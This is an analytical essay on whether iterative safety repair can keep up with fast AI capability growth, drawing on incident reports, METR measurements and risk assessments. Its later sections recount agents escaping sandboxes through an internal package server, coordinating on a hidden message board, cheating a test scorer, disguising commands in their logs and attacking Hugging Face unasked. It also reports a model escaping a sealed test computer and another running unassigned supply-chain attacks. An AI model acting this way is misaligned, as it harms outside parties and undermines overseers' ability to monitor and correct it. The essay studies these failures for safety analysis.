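# Whether continual safety maintenance can keep pace with AI capability growth

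## What continual safety maintenance is, and what keeping pace would mean

Continual safety maintenance is the practice of keeping AI systems safe by repeatedly finding faults, repairing them and checking the repairs as new models replace old ones. Most safety work at the large AI developers takes this form, partly because of how they make their models. They train a language model on a vast amount of text and then reward it for good answers, rather than writing it line by line like ordinary software, so they learn how it behaves by testing it. *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes the largest training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. People disagree about whether this practice can keep up as AI approaches and passes human ability.

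### One fault and its repair

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains fairly frankly how the company missed the problem. The update had done well on the company's prepared test questions, and the small group of users who tried it early had liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

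By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model is given before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later traced the problem to its training changes. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes favour answers that agree with them. Combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, this probably weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

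A more lasting repair took until August and came with GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, a system prompt is easy to change but has less effect than post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. OpenAI therefore scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores to set rewards in GPT-5's training. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early tests on live traffic, the share of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

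These results are good, but the comparison is with GPT-4o after OpenAI had rolled back the April version, so the figures do not measure the recovery from that version. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, also objects to the method. It accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement in the short term, but argues that training against one bad behaviour will not work in the long term because the model may learn to flatter in ways people fail to notice. The live measurements are some evidence against this worry, but they cannot settle it because they count only the flattery that graders recognise.

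The GPT-5 tests also found new weaknesses. The standard model did significantly worse than GPT-4o at refusing threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, and OpenAI promised to follow up. In October 2025, the company updated the model again to improve its replies to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a 65–80% reduction in unsatisfactory responses and introduces new test sets for the next round. Other developers work in much the same way. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the company largely dealt with some weaknesses through the system prompt and was working on fixes in training for future releases.

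### The basic terms

The GPT-4o episode shows a whole *repair cycle*: detecting a fault, diagnosing it, repairing it, and verifying and releasing the repair. The *cycle time* is the time from when a fault first occurs to when a verified repair is in use. For GPT-4o, it was about five days if the rollback counts as the repair, and fifteen weeks if only the retrained model does.

*Reactive safety work* begins after someone has seen a fault, whether in a lab test or in public use. If OpenAI's testers had caught the sycophancy before launch, fixing it would still have been reactive, though it would have happened earlier and taken less work. *Proactive safety work* tries to rule out a kind of failure before any system has shown it, for example by proving mathematically that a system cannot take certain actions.

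Much of the detection happens through *red-teaming*, in which people or other AI systems deliberately attack a model to find its faults. They often attack a *checkpoint*, a saved version of a model from one point in its development. The released model may no longer have the faults found in an early checkpoint, or may have new ones.

*Alignment* is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether the AI tries to accomplish the task it is given, from value alignment. Value alignment is the ability to hold to a set of principles and act reasonably when instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when the situation is unfamiliar. He considers value alignment more important in the long term and sees generalisation as the difficulty. As models get smarter, people use them in settings less and less like their training,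 and nobody can be sure that what the models learned will carry over.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that matches people at most cognitive work, though sources define the threshold differently. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Neither term marks when AI becomes dangerous. Pachocki points out that an AI can be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, if it surpasses enough of them.

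### Where the question comes from

In its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argued for learning from released systems. The company used to picture the arrival of AGI as a single moment when AI would leap from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that picture is right, people can prepare only by practising, which means treating today's systems with more caution than their power warrants, as OpenAI did when it initially held back its early model GPT-2. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It therefore favours *iterative deployment*, which means releasing each system, learning from its use, and applying the lessons to the next.

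The policy depends on the steps between systems being small enough for lessons to transfer. OpenAI partly concedes this when it describes insights from earlier models or other training methods as useful but not definitive for later ones. It also promises to act before risks fully materialise, but the measures it describes include starting work when the first signs of trouble appear and observing dangerous behaviour in secure tests. These measures are worth having, but they are early reactions to problems and do not rule out failure.

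Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, draw a sharper contrast in *R2AI*, dividing safety research into two camps. "Make AI Safe" covers work on an existing model through further training, red-teaming, and guardrails that block bad requests or outputs. They grant that these measures reduce known risks, but find them brittle, expensive and weak against risks nobody has encountered yet. "Make Safe AI" covers attempts to build safety into the design, through formal proofs or deliberately limited kinds of system. They also have doubts about these attempts, because designers cannot anticipate everything a system will encounter in an open-ended environment.

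The paper's own proposal, "safe-by-coevolution", is modeled on the immune system. The AI would face simulated and real attacks throughout its working life and adapt to each. The paper places this under "Make Safe AI" and distinguishes it from reactive patching, but the two overlap. The framework feeds each new attack back into training, which is a repair cycle, however fast and automatic. The difference is that each upgrade must bring the system back within a verified safety margin, so that safety carries over by induction from one version to the next.

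By September 2026, leaders of the top AI laboratories were warning that safety work could fall behind. Pachocki reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, was significantly better aligned than its predecessor. But he warned that progress in alignment might not outpace progress in intelligence by enough, and concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower capability growth so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

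Amodei gives two reasons. First, he writes that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now do more of the work of building their successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm, even if no worse aligned, could have done catastrophic damage.

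Both essays express alarm, but they are judgements by insiders with a commercial stake, not measurements. Testing their claims requires first defining "keeping up".

### Three meanings of keeping pace

One meaning is *matched improvement*: safety measures get better as fast as capability does. The Shanghai laboratory's version, the "AI-45° Law", says development should follow the diagonal on a chart of safety against capability. Sun and colleagues tolerate brief departures from the line, but hold that staying below it raises the risk of catastrophic misalignment, while rising above it may hold back innovation unnecessarily. Progress can be read off test scores under this definition, but the 45-degree angle is meaningless until somebody fixes the two scales. Ten points on a safety test are not equivalent to ten points on a mathematics test, and stretching one axis moves every model relative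 to the line.

Keeping pace can also mean *short delay*, in which the cycle time stays short enough that a fault does little damage before it is repaired. The acceptable cycle time depends on how fast the fault does harm and how soon a new model arrives with new faults. It also matters when the measurement starts. Sun and colleagues want to reduce the time between discovering a failure and recovering from it, which leaves out the time before anyone notices, and that can be long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a blog post about the company's report, points to an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous content, which the company had not noticed earlier. A repair within a day of that discovery would still have come after almost a year of exposure.

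The last meaning is *bounded risk*, in which the total risk from AI systems stays below a level that people are prepared to accept. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the model Claude Mythos Preview, separately estimates how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. The company judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and expected to have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026). Ratings like these show the direction of change but not its size, and they do not settle who should decide what is acceptable.

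These meanings come apart easily. For a simple case, take expected harm per month as the product

*R* = *n* × *p* × *h*,

where *n* is the number of actions a model takes in a month, *p* the chance that an action ends in a harmful failure, and *h* the average harm per failure. The figures below are invented. The capability index stands for any measure on which the successor scores twice as high as the earlier model.

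| | Earlier model | Successor, wide release | Successor, restricted release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Actions per month | 100 million | 100 million | 5 million |
| Harmful failures per million actions | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Harmful failures per month | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| Average harm per failure | $10,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cycle time | 3 days | 3 days | 30 days |
| Expected harm per month | $1 million | $5 million | $0.5 million |

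With the wide release, capability has doubled and the failure rate has halved, so safety has improved as much as capability. Repairs still take three days, but expected harm has risen fivefold because each failure now does ten times the damage. With the restricted release, the failure rate has not improved and repairs take ten times as long, but expected harm has fallen by half because the developer lets the model do much less.

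The same formula can be used to work out how fast the failure rate must fall to keep risk bounded. If use stays level and harm per failure doubles every year, the failure rate must halve every year to keep risk constant, falling to about a thousandth of its starting value after ten years. If use grows, the failure rate must fall faster. An average is a poor guide when a single failure could be irreversible, because no later repair can offset it.

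Something close to the wide-release column has already happened with Claude Mythos Preview, although Anthropic released it only to a limited group of customers. Anthropic's system card calls it the best-aligned model the company had released, by a significant margin, and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Behaviours related to deception had fallen by more than half compared with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic explains the higher risk by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice but leads clients up harder climbs, and the added danger can outweigh the added care. Similarly, a more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong, it often uses methods that are harder for users to follow, and people supervise it less closely because it usually does well.

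The failures were rare. Attempts to cover up a broken rule occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions with early versions, and Anthropic found no clear case in the final one. But in one incident, a tester told an early version to try to escape a sealed test computer, and it did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first used them internally. It had difficulty imitating long sessions on networked computers, where the trouble arose, in its automated tests. A 24-hour round of checks before internal use missed the most worrying behaviour, which staff found later by monitoring the model's use.

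## How fast capability and safety have each been moving

Several groups publish estimates of how fast AI capability is growing, and most put the doubling time at three to seven months. Safety has no comparable figure, only incident counts, test scores and risk ratings that use different scales.

### The time horizon

The best-known measure of AI capability is the *time horizon*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. This length indicates how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

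METR uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score all of them automatically. It pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each. It then runs a model six times on every task, checks for runs in which the model cheated the scorer, and fits a curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this step as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which amounts to

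*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*).

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *P* is the model's chance of success, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50% horizon, the value of *t* at which *P* is one half. Setting *P* to 80% gives *t* = *H* / 4^(1/*b*), so the 80% horizon is always shorter.

A model can consistently succeed at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

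METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. In January 2026, it released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and its estimates of growth became much faster. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave a figure for the 80% horizon and found that models were ahead of the earlier trend on its own cybersecurity tasks.

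| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, first estimate, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR, larger task set, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| UK AI Security Institute, 80% horizon | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| METR, larger task set, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of starting date. Growth sped up around 2024, when developers began spending heavily on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power and is no longer growing from a small base. The argument is plausible, but METR's chart is no longer a good way to test it.

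On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. To place a model, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it cannot, and it was running out of hard ones. The problem had already begun with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. METR's 12-hour estimate for that model had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The top of that range is almost four doublings above the bottom, or eleven months of progress at the fastest rate in the table and over two years at the slowest.

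The measurements also arrive late. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and it skips some models altogether.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar and that software tasks are a poor guide to general intelligence. A higher bar gives much shorter horizons. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, and its 80% horizon was about 4 hours, which corresponds to *b* = 1 in the formula. If the curve kept that shape, the 95% horizon would be about 50 minutes and the 99% horizon about 10 minutes. METR has too few short tasks to check the 99% figure, so this is only an illustration.

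How reliable an agent must be depends on its use. An attacker can often try again after a failure, so an agent that breaks into a network half the time is already dangerous, while a developer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs it to succeed much more often. Marcus is right that the headline number is a poor measure of dependable work, but that does little to reduce concern about misuse.

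Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed too small and biased a sample of people. METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that the people it times lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job daily, so they probably take longer than that person would. These problems cast doubt on its estimates of how long the time horizon is, but they affect the growth rate only if the gap between the tests and real work is changing, and there is some evidence that it is.

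### A broader index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) is a Russian news report on OpenAI's internal measurements. It puts the index's growth at 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch's own estimate, and at 16.4 points a year since August 2025 by OpenAI's version.

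Index points mean little by themselves, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points is one every 3.7 months. Both fall within the range of the direct estimates, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the conversion comes from models that METR had already measured.

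Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether capability growth has sped up by checking which curves best predict data they were not fitted to. It reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Safety teams could plan around a steady doubling time. The worry is that AI systems will shorten it by doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity within its own AI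 development.

In August 2026, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the threshold. In September it reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure is rough, because Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Even if Claude did that 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). A twofold speed-up would have to come largely from help with the work that people still lead.

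METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It heard that AI was helping mainly as an assistant, which fits the arithmetic above.

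The cause is less certain than the speed-up. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that this number is very uncertain, that the index covers tasks which are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff using the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these polls very little weight. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

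Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

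*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says the model has probably not met the threshold. A stock-market filing of 10 November says the company has met it, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's direction.

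In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If so, Anthropic took almost four months to recognise it, about as long as capability takes to double on several of the estimates above. People who watched only released models had even less evidence. Mowshowitz notes that those models fit a single jump at Mythos with otherwise steady growth, and that the acceleration shows up when the unreleased ones are included.

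### What agents do on real research

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about its agents' daily work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November update estimated that in October the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The agents are useful, but they still fail at most of these longer tasks, so researchers cannot leave them unsupervised for long.

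Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. iXBT also reports that people still came up with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI warns against attributing the trend entirely to better models, since staff may have changed which tasks they delegate.

Naam makes the strongest sceptical case from these data. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, with the OpenAI figure adjusted for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. METR horizons estimated from index scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast from METR's chart.

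A fixed gap would only add a delay, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or under two years at 4.2 months each. A widening gap is a more serious objection, and the OpenAI figures allow a rough check of it. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the two success rates, using the middle of each range of task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The fit is rough because it uses only two points per month, and changes in the mix of tasks could produce the same pattern. Still, the result suggests how both sides can be right, with one looking at what agents sometimes manage and the other at what they manage reliably.

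A direct test of AI models' ability to do AI research also gave modest results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run, starting from a highly optimised entry. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The result is evidence against runaway improvement by these two models, but they predate the internal models behind METR's finding at Anthropic.

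### Why safety has no doubling time

A capability test usually looks for something a model can do fairly often, while a safety test often looks for something it does very rarely, so measuring safety takes many more trials. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops below 5% when *n* reaches about 3/*p*. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 interactions, testers therefore need about 300,000 trials without a failure, whereas METR's whole evaluation of a model takes about 1,000 runs.

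The trials must also resemble real use, which keeps changing as people give models harder work and more access. When a new kind of failure appears, researchers often have no earlier score to compare it with. For example, OpenAI could not plot sycophancy scores from before 2025 because it did not yet have a test for it.

An alternative is to count AI incidents. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index Report, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. He takes this 55% rise as evidence that safeguards are falling behind. The count alone doesn't show this, because it depends on how much people use AI, how often it fails and how many failures are reported. If use more than doubled while reporting stayed the same, failures per use would have fallen. Each incident also counts once, however much damage it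 did. Wray makes a stronger point when he adds that developers report results on responsible-AI benchmarks much less often than on capability benchmarks, which is one reason the safety trend is hard to see.

OpenAI's update reports that documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase among its major research areas. The company hired new people and moved existing researchers into this work. Growth picked up after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so much of it was a reaction to failure. More effort is a good sign, but effort is easier to count than results, and this increase could improve safety a lot or hardly at all.

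### Tests that mostly track capability

Even where safety scores exist and are rising, the gains may not come from safety work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined each model's results on ordinary capability benchmarks into a single score, then checked how closely each safety benchmark followed it. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability and with the computing power used in training.

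Scores on tests of alignment, truthfulness and resistance to a fixed set of attacks rose strongly with capability. Scores for bias, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and resistance to attacks that adapt to the model had a fairly low correlation with capability. More capable models tended to do worse on tests of sycophancy and of their potential to help with weapons.

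If a safety test largely measures capability, its scores will rise with capability whatever the safety team does. This is a serious problem for the idea of matched improvement, because such a test provides no evidence that repairs are keeping up with the faults that greater capability does not fix. A model that states fewer falsehoods because it knows more is still better, even if safety work did not produce the gain.

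Safety tests are more informative when greater capability leaves results unchanged or makes them worse. The fall in sycophancy from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is therefore better evidence of successful repair than a rising truthfulness score would be, because sycophancy tends to increase with capability. The correlations in the 2024 study may differ for today's models.

### Conflicting signs in 2026

Developers have increasingly added broader risk assessments to their benchmark scores, and the assessments can worsen while the scores improve, as they did for Claude Mythos Preview. Outside reviewers do not always accept the developers' ratings. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of the risk from automated research as "very low". Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few participants and loosely framed questions. It had also overlooked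 the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully, and METR later found that this was happening.

The evidence conflicts most sharply on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI calls it much better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK AI Security Institute tested both models in a simulated network for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that its targets trust. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

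Both claims could be true, because completing an attack takes willingness and skill. The completion rate is the share of runs in which the model tries, multiplied by how often its attempts succeed. Astra could have tried less often than Sol and still scored higher, but only if Sol's attempts succeeded less than 22% of the time (6.3 divided by 29.2). If Sol succeeded more often than that, Astra was also more willing, at least in this setting. The institute had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity, so the test shows what the models would do if those filters failed, not the rate that ordinary customers would face. Under those conditions, Astra, the newer model, completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol.

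## The repair cycle and how long it took in the incidents of 2026

The UK institute ran its test on a simulated network, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. OpenAI later published dates for most of the steps between the first sign of trouble and the repair. Those dates show where a developer loses time when a fault is serious.

### The five stages

A fault has to pass through five stages before a verified repair is in use.

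| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Common causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Logs, test results, complaints | A fault that somebody has recognised | Nobody monitors the activity, or staff see it and do not pass it on |
| Diagnose | Records of the fault | An explanation of its causes | The records are too long to read, or several causes act together |
| Repair | The explanation | A change to the model, its instructions or its surroundings | Retraining takes time, and changes to shared systems disrupt other work |
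| Verify | The change | Evidence that the fault is gone and that no new one has replaced it | Rare faults need many trials, and testers must think of new ways round the repair |
| Release | The verified repair | A repair in use wherever the fault could occur | Many systems and copies of the model need the change |

The stages don't always happen in order. A developer can often stop the harm before it understands the cause, as OpenAI did when it rolled back GPT-4o. If a repair fails verification, the developer has to diagnose the fault again, so one fault can go through the cycle several times. Detection is the hardest stage to time because people usually don't learn when a fault first occurred until much later.

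### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose that capability doubles every *T* months and that a fault takes *τ* months to get through all five stages. By the time the repair is in use, capability has grown by a factor of

2^(*τ*/*T*).

If *T* is 4 months, which is within the range of published estimates, capability grows by a factor of 1.4 during a two-month repair cycle, 2.8 during a six-month cycle and 8 during a one-year cycle.

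The delays at each stage add up, and capability growth compounds over the total. If each of the five stages takes a month, capability grows by a factor of 2.4 during the cycle, and eliminating one stage only reduces this to 2. To keep growth below 10%, the whole cycle could take no more than about 17 days, or about eight days if the doubling time fell to two months.

This growth matters because the developer designed the repair for a weaker model. A stronger model may get around it, or do more damage through the same fault before the repair is finished. But the formula measures only capability. Some faults get no worse as models improve, and a model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

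Cycle time alone does not show whether a developer is keeping up, because a large team can work on many faults at once. The backlog depends on how many faults arrive each month, *a*, and how many the team repairs, *r*. Starting from *B*₀ unrepaired faults, the backlog after *t* months is

*B*(*t*) = *B*₀ + (*a* − *r*)*t*,

and it keeps growing for as long as *a* exceeds *r*. A team that receives 12 faults a month and repairs 10 will have 24 more open faults after a year. Even a team that keeps up always has some faults open. By Little's law, a standard result in the mathematics of queues, the average number is the arrival rate multiplied by the average cycle time. Ten faults a month with a six-month cycle means about 60 open faults at any time.

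If *a* doubled along with capability while *r* stayed the same, a team with twice the repair capacity it needed would start to fall behind after one doubling. But nobody has shown that faults arrive in proportion to capability, and better alignment could make them rarer.

The model's main weakness is that it gives every fault equal weight. A fault that lets agents break into other companies can matter more than a hundred that produce rude answers. The model also counts only faults that somebody has noticed, so a developer that looks less carefully will appear to have a smaller backlog. Its predictions are also too pessimistic when one repair removes a whole class of faults. For example, if a developer really can cut its training systems off from the internet, it doesn't need to find every way an agent might misuse a connection.

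### How the Hugging Face attack developed

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many had no internet access, but agents could fetch software packages through Artifactory, an internet-connected program that OpenAI ran on its own network. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first used Artifactory to leave a message for other agents on 12 May. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

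An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

OpenAI had another opportunity to intervene on 27 June when, according to its technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network scanning. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can break into software, and also found that the agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before, and their heavy use made it unavailable on 4 July.

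OpenAI began its first repair on 5 July, when it opened a security incident, took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It had a rebuilt version running early the next morning, with the known route to administrator rights blocked. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the repair, agents reached the internet again through a separate flaw. The repair dealt with the flaws OpenAI knew about, but the agents still used a program that was connected to the internet, and any other flaw in that program could let them out.

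The agents soon had a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that over 50 agents joined the board within a few hours and sent more than a thousand messages. Roughly 1,200 agents used it in the following days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took some internal data and private source code.

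Hugging Face responded before OpenAI knew about the attack. Dubach, a blogger whose account is based on Hugging Face's timeline, writes that the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and that the company cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data.

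On 19 July, a separate alert flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably behind the attack. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

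### Why diagnosis took weeks

OpenAI knew by 20 July that its agents were involved, but working out why they had done it took much longer. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent.

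Some of the records were also false. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Investigators still have to check an agent's record of its own actions, which takes more time.

OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had encouraged some of this behaviour by rewarding agents when they cheated successfully, which made similar cheating more likely later.

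OpenAI and METR emphasize different motives for the agents' behavior. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. METR finds that the agents could already work out the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. The agents wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI describes the same mistake, but the difference in emphasis matters for the repair. Hiding the solutions more carefully would help against agents that want to steal answers, but it would do little about agents that already have the answers and want to fool the scorer.

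A fuller diagnosis would take longer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to reproduce the behaviour by running the models. The most thorough method would be to remove parts of the training data and see how the behaviour changes. Narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner, so a developer could start repairs based on those facts while the deeper work continues.

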